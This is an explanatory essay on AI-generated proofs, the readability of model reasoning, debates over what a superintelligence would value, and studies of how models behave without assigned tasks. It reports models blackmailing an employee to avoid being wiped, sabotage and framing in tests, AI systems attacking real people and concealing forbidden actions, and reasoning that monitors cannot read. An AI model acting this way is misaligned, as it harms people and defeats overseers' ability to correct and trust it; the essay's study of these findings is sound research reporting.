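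In another case that October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that confines the zeros to a band instead of a line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. The conjecture compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the permanent adds up a product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of those products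 instead of adding them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but the minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. The new proofs show that with any method built from additions and multiplications, the work of finding the permanent must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the table's size.

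Anthropic's version has a 70-page paper, which Claude wrote, and about 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had worked through it when it came out, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, as Zhang (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Seventy pages is a normal length for a serious paper, so people can at least read it.

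### How long would a full reading take?

The Riemann proof allows a rough calculation of what "too much to follow" means. Suppose that a reader needs one minute for each line of Lean, and works 1,800 hours a year:

17,000,000 lines ÷ 60 lines an hour ≈ 283,000 hours

283,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours a year ≈ 157 working years

One person would need about 157 working years, or about four careers, to read the code. Even at ten seconds a line, it would take 26 years. A team of 157 people could read it in a year, but no member would have read more than a small part. Large human projects have had the same problem. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many different authors.

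The Riemann proof did not stay at 17 million lines for long. By 25 November, as Rubinstein reports, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in two far shorter editions, and the compact one passed every check the next day. At the same reading speed, the figures are:

| Version | Lines of Lean | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 157 |
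| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 2.8 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 0.7 |

Each line of the compact edition may well take longer to read, so the last figure is probably too low. Even so, the time needed to read the proof fell from four careers to a few years for a determined person, and the shortening took five days. Much of the original length did not come from the difficulty of the ideas. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's admission that he had made the code long partly as a joke, and that he was also joking when he announced that a written version would run to 250,000 pages. The real figure was 60,000.

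First proofs by humans are often clumsy too. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof, 500 pages long, that no general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel published a complete proof in 1824 that was six pages long. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his profession to give more credit to people who find a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

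Mathematicians have improved on a machine's proof about 3SUM, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and most experts assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that one can. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies the proof and strengthens the result, lowering the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about one per cent of the steps, ignoring fixed overheads, so its importance is theoretical. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams clearly understood the model's proof well enough to go further than it had.

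A long first draft is therefore poor evidence that an idea is too hard for people to follow. A proof that stayed enormous after people and machines had spent years trying to shorten it would be better evidence. Such proofs might exist, but the Riemann proof is too new for anyone to know whether it has a long core that nobody can shorten.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but in several studies from 2025 this reasoning was not always readable.

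In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 models that had learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. Most, though not the Claude models, sometimes produced passages that neither people nor other AI models could understand, then gave a clear final answer. The reasoning became harder to read on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the model seemed to be using the unreadable passages. Yet when he ran the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the unreadable text may therefore be a harmless leftover of training.

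In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI model score the reasoning of several leading models for whether a person could follow it and whether it included everything needed to reach the answer. The scores were high, but an AI model may be a poor substitute for a human reader if machines understand one another better than people understand them.

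In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained models on several styles of written reasoning and had 100 participants rate how easy each style was to understand. Training on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 produced the best-performing models, but participants found that style the hardest to understand.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these results, and developers can train models to write more clearly. Still, the results suggest that readability does not come automatically. Rewarding a model only for right answers does not specifically encourage it to write notes that others can follow. The people who learned from AlphaZero had an advantage because researchers had searched specifically for ideas that could be taught.

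### What these cases can tell us about interests

None of the cases is a clear example of something beyond human concepts. The Riemann proof seems to draw heavily on existing mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares the proof to the brute-force search of an old chess computer. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains important new ideas.

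Proofs in Lean are also a poor place to look for ideas that people cannot express. Everything in them rests on definitions in a language that people designed, so they can only contain what people are able to write down, though a definition could still be too intricate for anyone to hold in mind. AlphaZero is a fairer test in this respect because it learned chess from the rules alone, and grandmasters still picked up some of what it had found.

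In every case, though, people had set the goal. Programmers told AlphaZero and AlphaGo what counted as winning. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months rather than simply asking for a proof. So these cases only show how people cope with baffling methods. They cope fairly well, given time and help from other machines, and can often use a result long before they understand it.

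That success depended heavily on knowing the goal. A Go player can learn from an odd move because the aim is still to surround more territory, and the Lean volunteers could accept 17 million unread lines because people had written down in advance what the last line should prove. If a machine had chosen its own theorem, the same checkers could have confirmed that it was true, but somebody would still have had to read the statement and work out why the machine had chosen it.

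## What would a superintelligence want, and would people interest it?

AlphaZero aimed to win at chess because its programmers rewarded it for winning. A superintelligence might also get its aims from its makers, but it might arrive at new ones by reasoning, or drift into them as it kept learning. People should be able to describe fairly easily the aims they chose or the ones it picked up from human writing, but they might lack the concepts to understand a value that only a better mind could discover.

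### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. His argument depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. An agent finds a good plan by searching through possible plans for one that scores well, and the search works the same way whatever the score measures. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the scores in a chess program, it will search for the surest way to lose instead of the surest way to win, with no loss of skill.

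Bostrom then pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that intelligence could change what an agent wants. A very intelligent agent would presumably learn what is good, and perhaps nobody can believe something is good without wanting it. Bostrom's first answer draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A driver who learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed stops only because she also wants to live. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth about goodness and keep counting grains of sand.

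Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom adds that the thesis could still be true even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also have a design so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs or desires.

He even allows that there could be objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. He argues that an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and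 it may be, but the man could still be very good at planning to get what he wants.

All this makes a good case that highly intelligent agents with strange goals are possible. But Bostrom's answer about moral facts has a weakness. By definition, a superintelligence excels at practically every kind of thinking, and moral philosophy is a kind of thinking. The word "practically" allows for a superintelligence that can't understand moral facts, but the argument doesn't show what one that could understand them, as the objector expected, would want.

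### Would a better reasoner discover what matters?

Moral realists think that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them, so a better reasoner might discover them. The philosopher Tim Mulgan discusses this possibility in *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. He contrasts Hume with Immanuel Kant, whose followers, he says, think that knowledge should change what we want and that the desires of rational beings would eventually converge. Mulgan admits that convergence seems unlikely for machines built for purposes as different as making paperclips, fighting wars and comforting the lonely. A machine might also be extremely good at getting what it wants without being rational in the Kantian sense.

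He thinks the dispute still matters to anyone who hopes for a friendly superintelligence. He argues that a machine would have to understand what it is like to have goals that can fail and relationships that can go badly in order to look after people reliably. Only a rational agent could understand that, he argues, and if Kant is right, rational agents converge. The first claim is doubtful, because a good vet can look after a tortoise without knowing what it is like to be one.

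Mulgan suggests that the convergence might begin with knowledge, which every agent wants because it helps with almost any goal. In trying to understand the universe, a superintelligence might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value that people have missed, and it might then freely abandon its earlier aims.

Mulgan thinks this need not be good news for people. The God or the purpose might have nothing to do with us, and machines designed to be friendly might "realise that we do not matter at all". Kant's own view offers more hope. He thought the moral law bound every rational being and forbade treating any of them merely as a means. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would converge on this view, but if they did, people would count, however slow they seemed.

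Mulgan's suggestion is probably the best argument that a superintelligence would have interests people could never understand. A cosmic purpose, unlike the goal of making paperclips, might be beyond human concepts. But he gives no evidence that such a purpose exists, and argues only that we cannot rule it out until we understand the universe ourselves.

### Would it act on what it found?

Even if a superintelligence discovered what is valuable, it might not care. People often know what they ought to do and do something else, and some psychopaths can explain why violence is wrong. A Kantian can reply that these people are not fully rational. But if being fully rational includes acting on moral knowledge, we cannot infer that a machine is fully rational from its skill at physics or planning.

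An agent has a reason to protect its present goal because, as Bostrom points out, it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. A paperclip maximiser that expected moral philosophy to weaken its interest in paperclips would therefore have a reason to avoid the subject.

Bostrom also describes reasons an agent might change its goals on purpose. It might want to convince others that it would keep a bargain, or storing a complicated goal might take up more memory than it was worth. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. If developers trained an AI to want whatever is truly good, it would act on a moral discovery just as a paperclip maximiser would act on a discovery about steel. The realist's hope would then depend on how people had trained the machine as well as on its intelligence. People would also face the danger Mulgan describes,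 because the machine would follow the truth about value even if people had no place in it.

### Starting from human writing

The orthogonality thesis covers many minds that nobody will ever build. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, say that it is "not a free orthogonality", because a system's purpose constrains its design. For example, software that finds family photographs needs computer vision but not algebra. They warn against assuming that an arbitrary AI will resemble people, but think people might deliberately design one that does. They propose starting with emotional drives that humans share with other mammals, such as attachment and playfulness, and letting the AI learn the rest from human culture.

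Today's developers start from human culture instead. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further, rewarding some kinds of answers and discouraging others, so its values do not start at a random point on Bostrom's graph. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) compares what Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Opus would want if it could reflect at length with what a median human would want. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks choosing between the two would be "a pretty close call", but he is still very worried about future models.

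In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, takes the argument from origins further than Hubinger does. He thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all, and he expects any truly intelligent agent to have many flexible aims instead of a single fixed one.

Heylighen sees no reason for language models to want power or survival for its own sake, because they have no bodily needs and, in his view, no goals beyond those their users give them. An organism, by contrast, must keep feeding and repairing itself or it will die, so natural selection has given it many internal tests of what is good for it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These tests often conflict, as when hunger draws an animal towards food and fear holds it back.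 Heylighen considers this an advantage, because each test restrains the others and a different one can take over when circumstances change.

Heylighen's case against single-minded machines is that an agent faces too many possibilities to examine them all. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go about 4 × 10^88 ways, far too many for any computer to check. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. An agent has to ignore nearly all of these possibilities, so it needs a sense of what is relevant, which Heylighen thinks depends on values. Language models learned their facts and their values together, from the same human writing. If you ask one to design a paperclip factory, he argues, it will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. An AI that cared only about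 paperclips would lose this guidance and have too many possibilities to consider.

Heylighen is right that an agent needs shortcuts, but they need not resemble human values. In chess, which Heylighen uses as an example, AlphaZero had one aim and learned from its own games which moves deserved attention. He could answer that the world, unlike chess, has no fixed rules, and he does expect computing power to help most with well-structured problems. But an agent could keep one final goal and still be flexible about how to reach it, as a good general is when trying to win a war.

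Human writing is full of murders, swindles and coups, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those stories too. This is a more direct problem for his view that, because writers want readers to approve of them, language models' training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans.

### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Language models have already chosen harmful ways to pursue goals people gave them, though in invented situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a test in which a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an man at the company is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair, reasoning that they could not serve American interests if they were wiped. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence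 in systems that learned mostly from human writing.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the blackmail came from a gap in the company's safety training, not from training that accidentally rewarded it. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. An AI can therefore start close to human culture and pick up some bad habits from our science fiction.

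The researchers then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each copy turned to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
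| Examples of an AI resisting and explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most encouraging result came from training on examples of advice. In those examples a person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, yet the training changed how the AI acted when it faced one itself. The copy trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, practice on situations like the test mostly just improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such practice, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

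In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. After this kind of training, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The training had evidently taught the models about a character without making them fully adopt it.

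Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed hacking attacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write out may reveal less about what it is trying to do.

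The May study and Lindsey's update are compatible, since some training can carry over even if most does not. Together they support a modest version of the argument from origins. An AI that learns from human writing will probably begin with aims people can recognise, some good and some bad. Whether it would keep the good ones as it became far more capable is much less certain. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

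### Curiosity as bits saved

Some writers hope that a superintelligence would value people because it was curious about them. Schmidhuber has been trying since 1990 to define curiosity precisely enough to build it into a machine. According to Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, a curious machine should store everything it observes and keep looking for shorter ways to describe it. It earns a reward whenever it finds one:

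```
reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)
```

Here *C* is the number of bits the machine needs to describe its whole history using a given model. Both models describe the same history, so the difference in *C* measures only what the machine has learned.

Suppose a machine has measured the height of the sea every hour for a year, and the figures take up 70,000 bits. It discovers that the tides follow the moon and the sun. The rule and the small corrections it still needs take up 20,000 bits, so the machine gets a reward of 50,000, one for each bit saved. If it studies the same figures the next day and learns nothing new, it gets no reward.

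Under the formula, a dark room is boring because the machine can already predict everything it will see, and the static on an untuned television is boring because it contains no pattern to learn. Interesting things are those the machine cannot yet predict but can learn to. Schmidhuber calls something beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the observer's description is getting shorter. He applies the idea to music, jokes and physics. In his account, Newton's law of gravity makes it possible to describe the motion of falling objects far more briefly than by recording each fall separately.

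Schmidhuber's theory seems too neat to explain human taste. People go back to songs they know by heart, which he would have to explain by some other kind of pleasure. But the theory is definite enough as a design for a machine that anyone could work out what the machine would do.

### A million bits from one seed

Humans seem like a good subject for such a machine to study, because we are complicated without being random and keep producing science and art. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Schmidhuber argued that AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave him a counterexample after a talk in 2009.

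The counterexample uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number, called a seed, into a long string that looks random. Suppose that a device turns a secret seed of 128 bits into a string of a million bits. The curious machine can find no pattern in the string, so it has to store all million bits. It cannot guess the seed either, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Then the device reveals the seed. Now the machine needs to store only the seed and the generator, which might take up 5,000 bits:

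1,000,000 − (128 + 5,000) = 994,872 bits saved

For comparison, a novel of 100,000 words has about 600,000 characters, and a good model of English needs roughly one bit per character. Even if a machine could compress the whole novel to nothing, it would save only about 600,000 bits. It could build huge numbers of the devices and collect rewards continuously without human involvement. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would seem hollow to us, but a machine that wanted only short descriptions would have no reason to mind.

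The trick might not work twice, depending on what "old model" means in Schmidhuber's formula. The second time, the machine already knows the generator, and the device produces another million bits from a new seed. The formula compares the old and new models on the same history, which now includes the revealed seed. If the old model already contained the rule "when you see a seed, use it to rebuild the string", it could shrink the string just as well as the new model, so the reward would be zero. But if "old model" means the description the machine had stored before it saw the seed, that description still contains the million bits in full. Replacing them with the seed would save 999,872 bits, and the trick would earn a reward every time.

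Schmidhuber's paper gives some support to both readings. His simplest measure of a model is the length of the program that reproduces the history, which suggests that the trick would keep earning reward. But he repeatedly says that the reward is for regularities the learner did not know about, and a machine that uses a familiar rule for the thousandth time has not discovered one. The stricter reading is closer to his purpose. He also offers a measure that penalizes computing time, but it adds only one bit whenever the time doubles, so it would hardly discourage the trick. Rebuilding the string in ten million steps would add about 23 bits.

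On the stricter reading, the machine would have to find patterns that it needed to work out, but it still would not need people. It could build devices with hidden rules and make the puzzles harder as it improved. Cellular automata and pure mathematics might keep it occupied indefinitely. So Yudkowsky's device may fail after the first few times, but his conclusion still holds, because people are only one source of learnable patterns and probably not the most efficient.

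The objection applies mainly to a machine with no other aims. In Schmidhuber's paper, designers can add the curiosity reward to rewards for other tasks, which could include looking after people. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, more generally, asking how an agent could get the most of what it wants if it cared about nothing else. They cite experiments from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in conditions that favoured groups with small populations. None of the beetles learned to eat less. Some laid fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. Natural selection doesn't plan, so the comparison with a superintelligence is loose, but it illustrates that there may be ways to meet a target that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

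### From fascination to ants

Schmidhuber does not expect AIs to stay fascinated by people. His theory suggests that once a machine had learned to predict us as well as it could, it would have nothing more to gain from watching us. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, he adds that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, with whom they can compete or cooperate. Politicians are interested in politicians and frogs in frogs, so he says superintelligent AIs will be interested in one another, and about as interested in people as people are in ants.

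The two reasons conflict somewhat. If interest depends on how much there is to learn, a creature need not resemble the observer to be interesting, and some biologists have spent their careers studying ants. Even if most AIs ignored people, a few might specialise in studying them.

Schmidhuber finds the comparison with ants reassuring, because we do not kill ants merely for being less intelligent than we are. He adds that all the world's ants weigh about as much as all its people, though more recent estimates put them nearer a fifth. But people do kill vast numbers of ants when they plough fields or build houses. Ants survive as a group, even though many nests are destroyed, because they are small and numerous and can live almost anywhere. Humans would be more vulnerable because they are large, breed slowly and need a lot of farmland.

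He also expects the AIs to leave Earth and "march out to where the resources are" (Axios, 2017). Whether they would take what people need as they leave depends on how they use resources, regardless of what they find interesting.

Schmidhuber is much less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he says that attempts to ensure that there will only be friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argues that once anyone can give an AI any goal, people will create AIs with many different goals, some in conflict with our own, and the AIs whose goals help them multiply will come to dominate. Heylighen, who dismisses most stories of hostile AI, has a similar worry about agents that can copy themselves, because they might evolve aims of their own and compete with people for electricity. In that case, what AIs ended up wanting would depend on what helped them multiply, rather than on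 human writing or curiosity. Their aims might be dangerous, but a desire for more electricity and more copies would not be hard to understand.

### How many people, and in what condition?

The best-known appeal to a machine's curiosity comes from Elon Musk. Fortune (2023) reported his plan for "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy us because we are "an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in Man of Many). In July 2023 he told an audience that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", according to Fortune. He presents the plan as less than ideal. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause does not seem realistic.

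His idea has some merit. Humanity is the only known civilisation, and a curious machine that destroyed it could not get it back. The machine might also learn more from people who were free. Naturalists see things in a forest that they would never see in a zoo, and nobody could study a stock market or the growth of a language by keeping a dozen people in a room.

A curious machine would compare people with everything else it could study using the same land and energy, which is a harder test than comparing them with nothing. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "happy, healthy, free humans" are an inefficient way to produce truths. This is hard to dispute if the machine wants as many truths as possible, whatever they are about. The objection would not apply to a machine with a particular interest in people, but someone would have to give it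 that interest.

Even a machine that was especially interested in people might not need all of them. By 2015 the 1000 Genomes Project had sequenced the genomes of 2,504 people, enough to find nearly all the common single-letter differences in human DNA. Lives and cultures vary in ways that genes do not, so a machine might want to observe millions of people, but curiosity alone seems less likely to make it want eight billion. It might also be content with records, since Schmidhuber's curious machine keeps all its data.

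A superintelligence that found people interesting might still treat them badly. A researcher may learn most from putting a subject under stress, and a machine that wanted to know how people behave in famines might have a reason to cause one. Musk compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which people try to protect. Chimpanzees do interest people, but medical researchers spent decades infecting them with hepatitis and later HIV, partly because they are similar to humans. The United States government did not decide to retire the last of its research chimpanzees until 2015. The species is endangered, with perhaps 300,000 at most left in the wild.

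Interest in a species can turn into concern for it. Jane Goodall went to Gombe in 1960 to study chimpanzees and spent much of her later life campaigning to protect them. But she already had a human capacity for affection, which a curious machine might lack.

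## What do today's AI systems do when no one gives them a task?

Researchers can already give a language model free time, with no assigned task, and see what it does. This free time is rather artificial, because a model does nothing until somebody runs it, and researchers have to keep prompting it for more text.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time without giving them a task: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. He described each model in its instructions as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model ran in cycles. At the end of each cycle it wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories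 and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the eighteen runs, including all six with OpenAI models, the agents built projects. In four runs, they experimented on themselves. In the other seven runs, including all three with Opus 4.1, they philosophised about their own nature.

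One of o3's runs began with ants. Ants find short routes by laying scent. An ant on a shorter route gets home sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants, while the scent on longer routes evaporates. Programmers have copied this method to find good routes through networks. In the first two cycles o3 outlined the subject and its uses in computing. In the third it considered how such programs go wrong, and proposed a second scent that would warn the simulated ants away from bad routes. Its formula divided the attractiveness of a route by

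```
1 + τ^γ
```

where τ is the amount of warning scent and γ controls how strongly the warning counts. If γ is 1, three units of warning scent make a route a quarter as attractive, and a route with none keeps its full attraction.

The model then worked out the mathematics of the simplest case, with only two routes, to find when the ants' choices would settle down and when they would swing back and forth. It argued that the warning scent could also keep a learning program away from dangerous moves. It designed a test in a simple grid world and wrote a simulation in Python. Since it could not run the simulation, it spent the last cycle reading through the code to work out what each step would do. It found four bugs, including a step that left out the scent's evaporation, and ended with a plan to fix them.

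The warning scent was already a known idea, though o3 called it a "new idea". James Montgomery and Marcus Randall proposed an "anti-pheromone" for this kind of program in 2002, and real Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding paths with a repellent. The project was still sensible, and o3 kept working on it.

The other agents' pursuits were just as easy to understand. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result". An Opus agent considered the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank, and decided its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

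No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is only slight evidence against instrumental convergence, because an agent with no particular goal has little use for extra time or power. In the blackmail test that Kutasov and colleagues describe, the models had a goal and faced a threat to it.

### Which tasks does Claude prefer?

Anthropic has studied a narrower kind of freedom with many more trials. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes a tournament among 3,600 tasks. Most resembled ordinary requests for help with coding, writing or analysis. The other 430 were more unusual, and included harmful requests and invitations to explore any topic the model liked.

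The researchers repeatedly showed the model two tasks and asked it to complete whichever it preferred. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A task gained more points when the model chose it over a highly rated task than over a low-rated one. Another AI model scored every task for difficulty, helpfulness, harmlessness and several other qualities.

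Like earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview ranked harmful tasks lowest, such as helping a car dealer's employee wreck a customer's car overnight. It also tended to prefer harder tasks, more strongly than any other model in the comparison. Because harder tasks also tended to be more novel and complex, Anthropic interprets this as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones.

The ranking changed only moderately when the researchers reworded the question. Most of the new rankings had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.89 with the original, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But when the researchers asked which tasks would be most helpful, the correlation fell to 0.48. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation explained, so the model's view of what was helpful accounted for about 23% of the variation in what it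 preferred.

Mythos Preview once chose an art project about an animal's sensory world over a cheap water filter. It described the filter as more useful but the art project as more captivating, and mentioned Thomas Nagel. It dismissed some other practical tasks because good guides already existed.

The model also showed a preference for inventing languages. The preference was just as strong when the researchers changed the task to inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems, but much weaker when they reduced inventing a language to compiling a simple vocabulary list. The model apparently preferred building something new and complicated, whatever the subject.

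Comparing thousands of unrelated tasks can mislead, since hard tasks differ from easy ones in many ways besides difficulty. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, researchers therefore also wrote sets of tasks that differed in one respect and were otherwise the same. Every Claude model they tested this way liked moderately difficult tasks best. The models disagreed about the extremes:

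| Model | Hardest or easiest tasks? | Some favourite tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Preferred the easiest | Urgent debugging, rigorous mathematics, technical explanations |
| Opus 5 | No clear preference | Tightly constrained mathematics and stories, inventing languages |
| Mythos 5 | Preferred the hardest | Stories, imaginary worlds, inventing languages, urgent technical problems |

So the preference for difficulty in the April results was not a steady trend across models. Preferred subjects also varied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, had already reported that the new model liked creative and narrative tasks more than Opus 4.8 did. Opus 5 stood out for liking puzzles with awkward constraints, such as devising a puzzle that is its own answer, or writing a history of physics in which Newton's *Principia* never existed. Sonnet 5 preferred helping people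 out of everyday practical problems.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latest models in the series, came out in November. Anthropic's recent system cards cover preferences of this kind in their welfare assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "few surprises" in the assessment of the new models.

### When Claude talks to itself

Anthropic has also had pairs of identical models talk to each other. For the April system card, researchers ran 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. Each conversation began with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context" and ran for 30 turns.

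Some earlier models showed a pattern that Anthropic first reported in Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and named the "spiritual bliss attractor state". Two copies of a model talking to each other would discuss consciousness, grow more and more effusive, and end up exchanging infinity symbols, celebratory emoji and affirmations in capital letters. Opus 4.1's conversations ended this way about 32 per cent of the time and averaged 1,306 emoji each. The pattern disappeared in the next generation, 4.5, and did not return in any later model in the comparison. Opus 4.5 averaged one emoji in every five conversations.

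The bliss may have come from feedback. When a model talks to a copy of itself, each copy's habits reinforce the other's, and nobody changes the subject. If each reply were only 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies as at the start (1.1^30 ≈ 17.4).

Another change in the models fits this explanation. Anthropic found that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 became increasingly distressed when a user kept criticising them, and that later models did not amplify their emotions this way. A general tendency to escalate could have produced both the distress and the bliss, and different training could have removed both. Anthropic did not test this, but it seems more likely than several models having a real interest in mysticism that their successors lost.

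The topics changed as well. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on "uncertainty", largely about its own experiences, and a different researcher might have counted many of them under consciousness.

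The newer models had trouble ending a conversation. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly ended up exchanging single emoji. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies ended by discussing, coherently but in circles, why they could not stop. In one case they wrote a sonnet about self-reference together and then tried to say goodbye. Each offered to let the other have the last word, then replied anyway. One sent a handshake and later a turtle, an image from their sonnet.

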